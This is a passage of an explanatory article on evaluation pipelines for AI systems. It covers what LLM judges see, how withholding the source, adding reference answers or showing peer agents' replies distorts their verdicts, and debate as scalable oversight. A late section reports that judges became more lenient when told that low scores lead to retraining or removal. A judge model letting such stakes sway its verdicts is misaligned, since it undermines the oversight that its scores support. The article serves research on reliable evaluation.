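# Observability and failure points in AI evaluation pipelines

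## The parts of an evaluation pipeline and what an evaluator can see

An AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does a set of tasks. In the simplest kind, a program sends the system questions, compares the replies with stored answers and counts the matches. Many current evaluations are more complex. The system under test may be an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools over many turns and changes files or databases, and a second language model often marks the results. An evaluation pipeline is the whole chain that turns a task and a system's behaviour into a reported score. Information can go missing, change or leak in wherever one part of the pipeline hands over to the next. For this reason, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as a product of the pipeline rather than a direct measure of what an agent can do.

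The evaluation pipeline is task → harness → evaluated system and its environment → transcript and final state → evaluator's view → verdict → parsed score → aggregate.

The harness is the software that sets up tasks, runs the evaluated system, calls the evaluator and records results. The evaluated system is the model or agent being scored, including its prompts, tools and control loop. In an agent, these parts around the model are called the scaffold. An evaluator is anything that returns a verdict, whether a language model, a program or a person. Anthropic calls an evaluator a "grader" in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

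### The τ-bench family

The τ-bench family of benchmarks is a convenient example because it has every part of the pipeline. The *τ³-Bench* announcement from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, dates the original τ-bench to June 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a scripted goal. The agent under test talks to this customer, reads and changes records through database tools, and must follow a written policy document. When the conversation ends, a program checks the final state of the database.

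The original τ-bench had a retail and an airline domain. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain where the customer also has tools, such as the airplane-mode switch on a simulated phone. It lists five kinds of check: a comparison of databases, assertions about the final state, natural-language assertions about the conversation, a check that the agent told the customer certain facts, and a match against expected actions. Each task uses a subset of these, and the telecom tasks use only the assertions about the final state. In 2026, τ³-bench added voice conversations and a banking domain with policies in 698 documents, and corrected older tasks. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks across the four domains. The newest benchmark in the series, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), has 53 tasks that test whether a system can build this kind of service agent.

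### From task to score

In an invented airline-style item, a customer wants to move a booking to Friday, and the policy allows the change for a $50 fee. The task's reference answer, which is the stored answer or end state that the evaluator treats as correct, is a database containing the Friday flight and the fee.

A task's author gives the harness an instruction, a starting state and success criteria, and these can disagree. Anthropic describes a pattern found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the instruction doesn't say where to save a script but the tests check for it at one particular path. An agent can follow the instruction and still fail. Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 19 tasks in version 4.0 by updating instructions, environments and verifiers. A task description can also omit information that a reviewer needs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*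 (2026) notes that τ³-bench's database and task descriptions were written separately, so the expected behaviour may depend on a record that the description never mentions. A reviewer who has only the description can't see that record, although the agent can look it up.

Next the harness builds the environment and gives the agent its prompt, policy and tools. The environment may lack something the task needs. Dong and colleagues found a task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, about the battery level on a virtual machine whose power-supply directory was empty. The harness can also give the agent too much, such as a readable copy of the expected answer. In the τ-bench family, the environment includes a simulated customer, which is a language model and makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues report that this customer has an error rate of 40% in the retail domain, with 12% critical errors,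 against 16% and 6% in telecom, where the customer's tools constrain what it can do. The simulated customer presumably causes some of the failures that are counted against the agent on a leaderboard.

A run produces a transcript, which records the messages, tool calls and tool results, and a final state, which is the condition of the files, database or machine when the run ends. The two can contradict each other. For example, the agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Transcripts are also incomplete in practice. Dong and colleagues list screenshots, tool responses, timestamps and state transitions among the things missing from logs, and without them nobody can work out afterwards why a run failed.

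The harness then assembles the evaluator's view, the exact input that reaches the evaluator after templating, shortening and filtering. If the template has slots only for the customer's request and the agent's final message, the evaluator doesn't see the $50 rule, the tool results or the database. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, notes that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt, the policy or the tools that the evaluated system called.

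With the view in hand, the evaluator returns a verdict. The terms for evaluators and their mistakes are these, with examples from the airline item:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A language model used as an evaluator | A model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent kept to the policy |
| Checker | A program used as an evaluator; software engineers call it a test oracle | A script compares the final database with the reference |
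| Source material | Everything the output had to respect: instructions, policy, retrieved passages, tool results | The rule that a change costs $50 |
| False pass | A wrong result that the evaluator accepts | The agent never charges the fee, and a judge that reads only the last message passes the run |
| False fail | A right result that the evaluator rejects | The agent charges a gift card, as the policy permits, but the script accepts only a credit card |
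| Balanced accuracy | The mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone; 0.5 is chance | A judge that flags 80% of faulty runs and leaves 60% of sound ones alone scores 0.70 |

Evaluations can wrongly fail capable systems as well as odd ones. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the task's author had planned, but the evaluation scored the run as a failure.

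When a judge writes free text, code has to extract a grade or a list of defects from it before the verdict can become a number, and this step also loses information. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues stored at most 12 defect descriptions per response, and one judge's report reached that limit on 397 of 1,080 responses. They kept the full reports in a longer run and got the same overall result, so the limit probably did not produce their finding. In another experiment, they had to determine which of a judge's complaints referred to errors that human annotators had marked. They tried one matching method based on overlapping quotations and another that used a small language model. When the judge had not seen the source material, the two methods gave the same result for only 70% of the marked errors, even though both were applied to the same judge text.

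The last part of the pipeline is the aggregate score, and the same set of verdicts can produce very different scores. If an agent passes a task on 75% of independent attempts, the chance that all of three attempts succeed, written pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds, pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A customer-service team would care about the 42%. Neither number shows whether the agent, the simulated customer or the checker caused a failed run.

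### What no evaluator can recover from its view

Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a corpus of answers that systems generated from retrieved passages, with errors marked by human annotators. One user wanted to know what people pay on average to put a second floor on their home. After retrieving three passages, the system replied that they gave no way to determine the cost. The annotators marked this as contradicting the source. A judge shown only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three independent runs, understandably, since a careful system should decline to guess when information is missing. When the same judge also saw the three passages, it flagged the answer because one passage "provides a range for the cost of a second floor addition", starting at $100 to $300 per square foot.

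A blind judge evaluates a reply without the source material, while an informed judge has access to it. The same reply would have been correct here if the passages had not mentioned cost. A blind judge sees no difference between the two situations, so whatever verdict it gives is wrong in one of them, and greater intelligence would do little to help.

This generalises into a limit on observability. If two cases look identical in the evaluator's view but deserve different verdicts, no evaluator can be reliably right on both from that view alone. Write V for the view and Y for the verdict a case deserves, sound or faulty. The best an evaluator can do with each view v is to return whichever verdict is commoner among the cases that produce it, so

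best attainable accuracy = Σᵥ max[ P(V = v, Y = sound), P(V = v, Y = faulty) ].

Suppose an assistant replies in 100 runs, in identical words, that its passages do not state a price. The reply is true in 70 runs and false in 30, and the evaluator sees only the reply. If the evaluator passes every reply, it is right 70 times, and no other policy has a higher expected accuracy. Flagging 30% of the replies at random, to match the known fault rate, gives an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Both policies have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, because an evaluator that cannot tell true replies from false ones flags the same share of each on average.

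Suppose the view also shows whether any passage contains a dollar sign. If 60 runs have no dollar sign and 58 of those are sound, while 40 have one and 28 of those are faulty, the cap rises to 58 + 28 = 86%, even though the evaluator still has not read the passages. It needs only enough information to separate the cases that call for different verdicts. Kumar and colleagues state this condition formally: a reduced picture of the source material is adequate if it never merges two situations where some output would be acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other. They also cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so a better judge downstream cannot restore what the template dropped.

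The limit is reliable because it follows from arithmetic, but it is harder to apply to a real judge. Real views are seldom identical word for word, and nobody knows the probabilities in the formula. Kumar and colleagues do not estimate them. They found that their three blind judges scored within a narrow band, which they call a plateau rather than a measured bound.

A blind judge can also use facts from its training data to flag an error such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" without a source. This is consistent with the formula, because that sentence is false in every case where it appears. The cap for that view is therefore close to 100%, and the judge's training lets it reach the cap. The limit matters less in practice when the missing material is public and stable, but training data doesn't help the judge check a customer's booking or last week's refund policy.

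A judge that relies on its own knowledge is unreliable even on general-knowledge questions. Using question-answering items from the HaluEval corpus, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge shown only an answer wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers, and that adding the question raised this to 54%. They suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and use it as the standard, but this is unconfirmed because the prompts for the two conditions also differed in wording. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that a judge relying on its priors may penalise a valid approach merely because it is unfamiliar. The systems it surveys address this by letting the judge query a database, rerun code or look up a document before it decides.

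### Evidence that is missing, unused or misleading

When a judge gets a case wrong because it lacked evidence, there are three possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

The evidence may never have reached the judge, as with the second-floor answer. In that case, the limit on observability applies in full. An evaluator can find the fault by comparing the judge's input with what the evaluated system received, then fix it in the harness or the template.

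A judge may also receive the information it needs and fail to use it. On HaluEval's summarisation items, giving the judge the whole source document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not make use of a document that long. Length is not the only cause. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with small edits to the text under review, some of which changed the quality being judged and some of which did not. Judges that stayed steady under the harmless edits (0.945 on a measure of stability) scored only 0.319 on responsiveness to the edits that mattered. The judges tended to notice when an edit broadened a claim, but largely missed edits that made a claim more certain. All of these changes were visible in the text the judges received, so a fuller template would not have helped.

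The remaining possibility is that the evidence arrived with something misleading. In a test on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the original article and a correct summary written by a person. The judge then marked as unfaithful many faithful sentences that it had accepted when given only the article. By the formula, extra text never lowers the best attainable accuracy, because an ideal evaluator could ignore it, but real judges do not. Rerunning the same judge on the same items without the summary is enough to expose this fault, but a log that only confirms the article was in the prompt would not show it.

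## What judges miss when the source material is withheld

The limit on observability also limits how well a blind judge can do, but we can't infer from it how severe that limit is on real data. Kumar and colleagues measured the loss by running each judge on the same items with and without the source material. The model, sampling settings, instructions and scoring stayed the same, and the two prompts differed only in the block of text that held the source. A consistent change in the verdicts therefore comes from the source. Some of the change will be random because language models vary between runs, so the researchers took three samples per item to reduce this.

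The study used seven public datasets, all with existing labels or a program that could check the answers, so the researchers did not have to decide what counted as an error. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to see whether a more capable judge would need the source less. The blind judge usually received a list of error types to look for, and on some datasets it also saw the user's question or the earlier turns of a dialogue.

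The researchers counted a judge's free-text complaint if it appeared in at least one of the three samples. This raises both the number of errors found and the number of false alarms, meaning complaints about sound text. It adds more false alarms for the blind judge, which makes more complaints to begin with, and the researchers did not separate out this effect.

### Stronger judges without the source

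The cleanest comparison uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The sample contains 100 claims from each dataset, half of them supported. The judge only has to decide whether each claim is supported, so its answer can be compared directly with the human label.

The three judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The document helped on all 11 datasets and cut the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%. Model capability made very little difference by comparison. Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini per input token and 10 times as much per output token, but without the document it scored 0.587 to Gemini's 0.575.

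RAGTruth is a harder task because the judge has to find the faulty words, not just label a claim. The three judges read 250 answers that contained 384 marked errors, plus 50 error-free answers. The researchers scored the judges with the corpus's own method, which counts how many characters a judge's quotations share with the annotators' markings. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged text that was faulty) with recall (the share of faulty text that the judge flagged).

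| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The most capable judge scores 0.119 lower without the source than the cheapest judge does with it (interval 0.092 to 0.153). Capability seems to matter once judges have the source, since scores with it rise from 0.336 to 0.476 while scores without it barely change. On LLM-AggreFact, the scores of judges with the source were much closer together, perhaps because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for a better reader to score higher.

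The blind scores are low mainly because of false alarms. Blind judges flagged 69% to 75% of the text that annotators had marked as faulty, but they also flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers. That is roughly what indiscriminate flagging would produce. Informed judges raised fewer false alarms but still flagged 25% to 57% of the text in those answers.

A judge in production usually sees the user's question as well as the answer, but adding the question on RAGTruth changed the three blind F1 scores by only +0.014, +0.019 and −0.015. Giving the blind judge a detector for contradictions within the answer cut false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but it also reduced the share of marked errors found from 65% to 30%. The detector missed errors because a RAGTruth error typically contradicts a retrieved passage and may be consistent with the rest of the answer.

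Three judges are a narrow range, so none of this proves that a much stronger model would gain nothing.

### False alarms on news summaries

Withholding the source can make a judge raise more false alarms without making it miss more errors. On FRANK, a corpus of news summaries with a factuality label for each sentence, a judge without the news article caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.565. With the article, false alarms fell to 31% and balanced accuracy rose to 0.769, although the share of faulty sentences caught fell by about 8 percentage points.

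These figures are less reliable than the LLM-AggreFact ones because they depend on a small language model to match complaints to sentences. The improvement was also smaller in a separate test on error-free summaries from XSum, a news summarisation dataset. Access to the article lowered the false-alarm rate by 12.5 points in that test, but the researchers had predicted a drop of at least 20.

Someone who looked only at errors caught would conclude that the FRANK judge was better off without the article. The damage shows up when the judge has to compare two systems. If it flags the same share of faulty sentences, and the same share of sound ones, whichever system wrote them, then

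difference in flagged sentences = (share of faulty sentences flagged − share of sound sentences flagged) × difference in true error rates.

The multiplier is 0.93 − 0.80 = 0.13 for the blind judge and about 0.54 for the informed one. Suppose one summariser makes errors in 10% of its sentences and another in 30%. The blind judge would flag about 81% of the first system's sentences and 84% of the second's, and a 3-point gap could easily go undetected in a modest sample. The informed judge would flag about 36% and 47%, which shrinks the real 20-point difference by nearly half but leaves it visible.

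### Where the evidence for an error lies

A judge can notice a garbled sentence without seeing the source, but it can't tell that a price differs from the one in a retrieved passage. If blind judges miss errors because they can't see the source, showing it to them should help most with discrepancies like this.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on 49 error categories from four datasets. Before scoring, they coded each category by how much of the evidence for the error lies outside the output. They then compared this code with the change in the share of errors found when the judge received the source. The rank correlation was 0.646, where 1 means identical ordering. Providing the source raised the share found by 21 points on average for errors whose evidence was entirely outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points for errors visible in the text itself.

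IFEval tests instruction following with prompts whose requirements code can check, such as a format or length, so a program does the scoring. The blind judge saw the response and a list of possible constraint types, but not the instruction, and caught 37.5% of the violations, compared with 77.9% when it saw the instruction. A judge that never receives the system prompt is in a similar position for any rule that appears only there.

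The gain was also large on HaluEval's question-answering items, where the supporting knowledge raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852. On HaluEval's dialogues, accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639, and the interval for that gain includes zero. The long-document summaries also barely improved, as the previous section reported. The researchers suspect that document length is the cause, but it would not explain the dialogue result well. The summaries may also have improved little because the blind judge already scored 0.689 on them, probably by picking up clues in the faulty summaries that are visible without the document.

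Translation showed the opposite effect. When the judge received the English source sentence, it found 7 points fewer errors in German translations and 11 points fewer in Russian ones. The researchers think the source led the judge to focus on whether the meaning had carried over, in a language it reads less well than English, and less on other faults. They tested this on only one family of judge. Without these two language pairs, the overall correlation drops to 0.578, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The general pattern is therefore plausible, but its exact strength depends on which datasets are included.

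### An entailment graph in place of the judge

If access to the source matters so much, a simpler evaluator with the source might do as well as a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built one around an entailment model, a small neural network that estimates whether one statement follows from another and does not generate text. It works in these steps:

1. The program takes the requirements, the sentences of the source and the claims in the answer as the nodes of a graph.
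2. The entailment model scores pairs of nodes, and the program uses the scores to draw links for support, conflict, coverage and specificity.
3. The program looks for patterns in the graph that indicate a fault, such as a claim with no supporting sentence.
4. For each fault it reports the nodes and probabilities involved, so a person can trace why it flagged the claim.

On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors and the informed language-model judge found 91.5%. The graph raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer and the judge raised 7.5, so neither would be pleasant to use without further filtering. The graph was better on answers that put structured data into words, and the judge was better on question answering. This near-tie again depends on the model that matched the evaluators' reports to the marked errors.

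The graph structure accounted for much of the method's ability to find errors. On its own, comparing sentences pair by pair, the same entailment model found only 64% of them. It gave claims with a marked error a median entailment score of 0.986, against 0.995 for error-free claims, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them. The source was also essential. In a test on 166 answers without it, the graph marked every claim as unsupported, so it flagged every error but also raised 9.45 false alarms per error-free answer.

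On 200 pairs of HaluEval summaries, the graph flagged 96% of the faulty summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Good summaries reword and compress their sources, and the entailment model classified reworded content as unsupported. On LLM-AggreFact, the graph reached 0.621, well below the language-model judges given the same documents. A cheap evaluator of this type is therefore an option where answers stay close to the wording of their sources, but a poor choice for summaries.

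### Limits of the preprint

All three authors work for Hosho, and the prompts and run records are available only on request. They recorded 37 predictions, divided into 83 clauses that each had a numerical threshold. They stored these in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm that the predictions came before the results. The authors say that some did not, including the prediction for the FRANK comparison between the blind judge and the judge with the article, which they committed after seeing an earlier run.

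Of the 81 clauses tested in the paper, 32 met their bar. Counted by direction alone, 50 came out as predicted, 18 came out the opposite way and 13 showed no effect. That is a poor record for the paper's theory, which was meant to predict the judge's gain on individual items from quantities in information theory. The failures weaken the comparison of blind and informed judges less, because the clauses about capability on LLM-AggreFact and on RAGTruth's own scoring method all met their bars, and those results rest on public labels.

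Most of the other results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The paper reports many comparisons without a statistical correction for their number, and nobody checked the matching model's scoring of the free-text complaints. The size of the recall gain on RAGTruth depends on the matching method, so the LLM-AggreFact result is better evidence that the source helps.

### Other studies of judges and context

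Two older studies offer an independent check, although they were designed to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisor. They tested one proposal, debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The researchers withheld the relevant text from the judge and, for comparison, measured how the judge did with the full text.

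*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a language-model judge on questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. Without the story, the judge was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. With the story, it was right 92.5% of the time. Debate raised the accuracy of the judge without the story to 76%, partly because the debaters could show it quotations from the story that a program had verified against the text.

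This gap of about 44 points is much larger than the one on LLM-AggreFact, and the choice of questions probably explains a good part of it. The researchers picked difficult questions that every human annotator with enough time had answered correctly, so the questions could be answered from the story but would be hard to answer without it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on three reading tasks with four judge models. Every judge did best when it read the article itself, including the weakest, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. The paper concludes that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model". Kumar and colleagues describe this earlier work as covering a single reading task, which slightly understates its scope. A more important difference is that judges in the debate studies had to choose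 the right answer to a question, whereas a judge in an evaluation pipeline usually has to find what is wrong with an answer it has been given.

A judge may also lack information about the user. The best answer to a request such as "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person is pregnant or has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) sampled 3,580 queries from five widely used benchmarks and classed 76% of them as open-ended. They had language models write follow-up questions and answers that described a possible user, then compared pairs of models on 1,881 queries with and without this added context.

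When evaluators saw context that a model had invented for the query, agreement between them rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases the ranking of two models flipped. Evaluators also gave more weight to relevance and correctness and less to style. This differs from a missing passage or policy, because the original query never contained the information. Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy, because evaluators can agree and be wrong.

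In one setting, Malaviya and colleagues described an invented user to the evaluator but not to the model being evaluated. They wanted to find out which users a model's default answers suit, and found signs that these answers favour Western and high-income users. In an ordinary benchmark, giving the judge information that the model lacks would be unfair, because the model would lose marks for ignoring needs that nobody had told it about.

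A judge can do badly even when it has the right source material. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which measures how well judges use the source. Each of its 2,000 items has a question or summarising task, the source text and two responses. The judge must prefer a justified refusal over an invented answer, then the more faithful response, then the more complete one, and finally the more concise. It sees each pair in both orders and scores only if it picks the right response both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Because the judge always receives the source, the benchmark cannot measure how much having it helps.

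The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. When the source contained the answer, o1 correctly preferred a real answer over a refusal in 96% of pairs, but when the source did not contain the answer, it correctly preferred the refusal in only 48.4%. Only an informed judge could catch the wrong refusal in the previous section's second-floor example, but these results suggest that an informed judge may also penalise a refusal that was right.

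Some of the correct verdicts were partly due to luck. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations and check whether each correct choice rested on the intended criterion. Counting only the choices that did lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average, though GPT-4o is itself a judge and may have misread some explanations. Majority votes among three judges rarely beat the best of the three.

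On one part of the task, MiniCheck, a specialised model trained to verify claims against documents, picked the more faithful summary in 70.4% of pairs, compared with 59.2% for o1. Paraphrase is therefore not an obstacle for every specialised checker. The entailment graph may have failed on summaries partly because Kumar and colleagues used a general-purpose entailment model without training it further for the task. The general-purpose judges tended to be less accurate as the source and the responses grew longer, which fits the weak results on HaluEval's long documents.

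## Which added material helps a judge and which misleads it

Giving a judge the source material usually helps. A pipeline can also supply a stored correct answer, more documents, other agents' replies or a note on what the score is for, but some of these additions make the verdicts worse. Judges also sometimes ignore material that should change their verdict.

### Reference answers

Many pipelines already store a reference answer for each task, which makes it a cheap thing to add. FRANK has a human-written reference summary for every news article, and Kumar and colleagues used it to extend the comparison in the previous section, so that one judge read the same 310 summaries with four different views:

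| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Adding a correct summary to the article more than doubled the false alarms. Two more runs of the views that included a reference gave nearly the same results, but all these findings come from one judge and one corpus.

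This is probably because an article has many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed a bridge, damaged 40 homes and led the mayor to ask for state aid. The reference summary mentions the bridge and the homes. A system's summary mentions the bridge and the request for aid, and is equally faithful to the article. A judge that compares the two summaries flags the request for aid because the reference doesn't mention it.

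If the question is "Which river flows through Vienna?" and the reference is "the Danube", an answer that names another river is wrong. An output that differs in meaning from the reference must be wrong only if the reference and its rewordings are the only acceptable outputs. If other outputs are also acceptable, one that differs from the reference may be right or wrong.

The judge could still have found the mayor's request in the article. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it compared two short texts of similar shape because that was easier than searching a longer text for a passage that might not exist. They did not test this, but it fits the false-alarm rates. The judge with both texts had a rate of 70%, which is closer to the 85% for the judge with only the reference than to the 31% for the judge with only the article.

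On HaluEval's question-answering items, where each question has one correct answer, adding the reference answer to the supporting knowledge raised the judge's balanced accuracy by 0.051 (interval 0.033 to 0.067), from 0.852 to about 0.90. Balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.919, with the reference alone. That score is partly inflated because a correct answer repeats the reference, which gives the judge little reason to flag it. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer measure, and it was 88.2% with the reference alone and 85.0% with the knowledge alone. Kumar and colleagues ran this test after their planned experiments, but two repeats gave consistent results.

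In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) also found that a reference answer helps judges on questions with a known answer. Four small open-weight judges rated one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from 1 to 5. On average, they rated the correct answers 1.59 points higher than the wrong ones without the reference and 3.30 points higher with it. This was an easy test, because the correct answer was an exact copy of the reference, and judges given the reference were told to rate consistency with it instead of truthfulness. Even so, they gave 2.5% of these copies a rating of 3 or lower.

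### Wrong, diluted and selected documents

A bug in a harness could attach one item's passages to another item's answer. Kumar and colleagues imitated this on RAGTruth by giving the judge a different item's source, matched for task and length. False alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer without any source to 20.9, compared with 7.5 with the right source. (The 12.4 comes from a larger set of error-free answers, so the samples differ slightly.)

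The share of marked errors found also rose, from 61% to 76%, because the judge was flagging more text and some of the extra flags happened to match real errors. The rise is therefore not evidence of better judging. The judge's flags were reasonable in a sense, since the prompt presented the document as material the answer had to respect and the answer was unrelated to it, so the fault lies with whatever attached the document.

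Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right source was also there. The judge found 92% of the marked errors with the source alone, and 90%, 89% and 87% when 2, 5 and 10 irrelevant documents were added. About 85% of the source's benefit remained with ten documents, although the researchers had predicted that they would remove at least half of it. Ten documents is not many compared with the log of a long agent run, so I wouldn't extend this result to much larger volumes.

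One experiment tested how much of the source the judge needs by supplying the source in several forms for 166 RAGTruth answers. The judge in this experiment also saw the question and a typed list of requirements, which probably explains part of its lower false-alarm rate.

| How the source reached the judge | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
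| The three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Whole source, with numbered sentences and a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| The entailment graph, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

With only the selected sentences, 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the whole source but raised somewhat more false alarms. When the judge got the source without those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. So the selected sentences seem to contain most of what the judge needs to avoid flagging a sound claim.

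Numbering the sentences and requiring citations cut false alarms by about 14%, with almost no loss in errors found. The researchers had hoped for a cut of at least 25%, and because they made both changes at once, either could be responsible. The entailment graph was a bad addition when written out as text. The language model raised far more false alarms after reading it than the program that builds the graph raises on its own.

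They also tested what each part of the prompt contributes by including or leaving out the question, the source and the list of requirements in every combination. They averaged each part's contribution over every order of adding the parts (its Shapley value). The source accounted for the whole 32-point gain in errors found. The requirements removed the most false alarms, 3.59 per error-free answer, and the question improved neither measure. This breakdown was done after the fact. The planned analysis also counted the choice of evaluator as a factor, and its prediction failed. Each of these experiments on delivery was a single run with one judge.

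On HaluEval's long documents, showing the judge only the passages closest to each claim did not improve balanced accuracy, which went from 0.692 to 0.680, a change within noise. This suggests that length was not the judge's only difficulty, unless the selection left out passages that mattered. Asking the judge to restate the document before judging lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

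### Other agents' answers

In a multi-agent system, several models may answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. A judge of the final answer may see that exchange. Guerra and colleagues wanted to separate the exchange's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge.

Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. They then answered again after reading replies attributed to six invented people. The replies were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges rated the same revised answer with and without seeing these replies. The judges were the same four models plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, which judged answers on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

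The replies changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, the average probability a classifier gave that an answer endorsed a chosen false claim rose from 14% without replies to 33% after six wrong replies. A good judge should lower its rating when that happens. But the judges also changed their ratings of identical answers, in different directions.

The researchers estimated a sensitivity γ for each judge. When the replies come into view, the log-odds that the rating exceeds any given level change by

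γ × d, where d = +1 if all the replies are correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if all are wrong.

On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B had a γ of +0.64, so six correct replies multiplied the odds of a higher rating by e^0.64, or about 1.9, and six wrong replies divided them by the same factor. Gemma-2-9B had a γ of −0.33, so six wrong replies raised its odds of giving a higher rating by about 39%. A researcher would therefore overestimate the damage that wrong peers do if Mistral were the judge, and underestimate it if Gemma were.

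Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also had negative values. Qwen2.5-7B's value was close to zero on TruthfulQA but clearly positive on the other two benchmarks, so a judge's sensitivity on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Removing judges' ratings of their own model family didn't change any of the signs.

It is unclear why the directions differ. Perhaps some judges treat the replies as evidence, while others rate an answer higher when it appears next to bad replies. The statistical model doesn't include whether the answer agrees with the replies, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It also has no term for a judge that rates every answer higher or lower whenever any replies are visible. The judges returned only a number, with no reasoning that could have revealed the influence.

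The replies were invented one-line claims. A real exchange between agents might contain a calculation or quotation that the judge can check, and hiding it would then remove useful evidence.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when told what will happen to the evaluated model. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper in its 2026 programme.

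The experiment used 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks and one general benchmark. Each response was safe, subtly harmful, openly harmful or a refusal. Three open-weight judges labelled each one safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The baseline prompt was one sentence telling the judge it was a helpful assistant. The other three added, respectively, that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, and that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

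Across the two safety benchmarks, the added messages lowered the share of responses labelled unsafe by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the message. The shift was usually largest on subtly harmful responses. In the case the paper highlights, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the message about deployment. The researchers had expected that message to make judges stricter.

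The messages made judges more lenient less consistently than the paper suggests. The paper counts 58 of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and message as lenient, but this includes combinations with no change. In the detailed results, the share of responses labelled unsafe fell in 46 combinations, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Some of the falls were improvements. For example, the share of safe responses to one benchmark's prompts that Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labelled unsafe fell from 10% at baseline to 7.3% with any of the three messages. The messages seem to have mostly made judges less likely to label any response unsafe.

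I'm also not convinced that the consequences caused the shift. The baseline prompt had no added text, while each of the other prompts had a passage that began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the evaluation. A control with a neutral passage of the same length would have separated the effect of the stakes from the effect of the extra text. The lack of this control is more serious because threats and rewards moved verdicts in the same direction.

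Only DeepSeek-R1 produced reasoning that the researchers could inspect. They searched it for phrases about retraining, removal, deployment, stakes and strategy, and reported no matches in 4,560 judgments. They concluded that the influence does not show in the judge's reasoning.

A keyword search is weak evidence for that, because a judge could refer to the message in other words. Finding no matches is also surprising, since the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which I'd expect to turn up now and then in reasoning about dangerous chemicals, whatever the system prompt. And the detailed results cover only about 3,460 of this judge's 4,560 verdicts. I'd want to see the reasoning itself before trusting that result. Leaving such messages out of a judge's prompt is still sensible, since they can't help it decide whether a response is harmful.

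### Examples, new facts and custom policies

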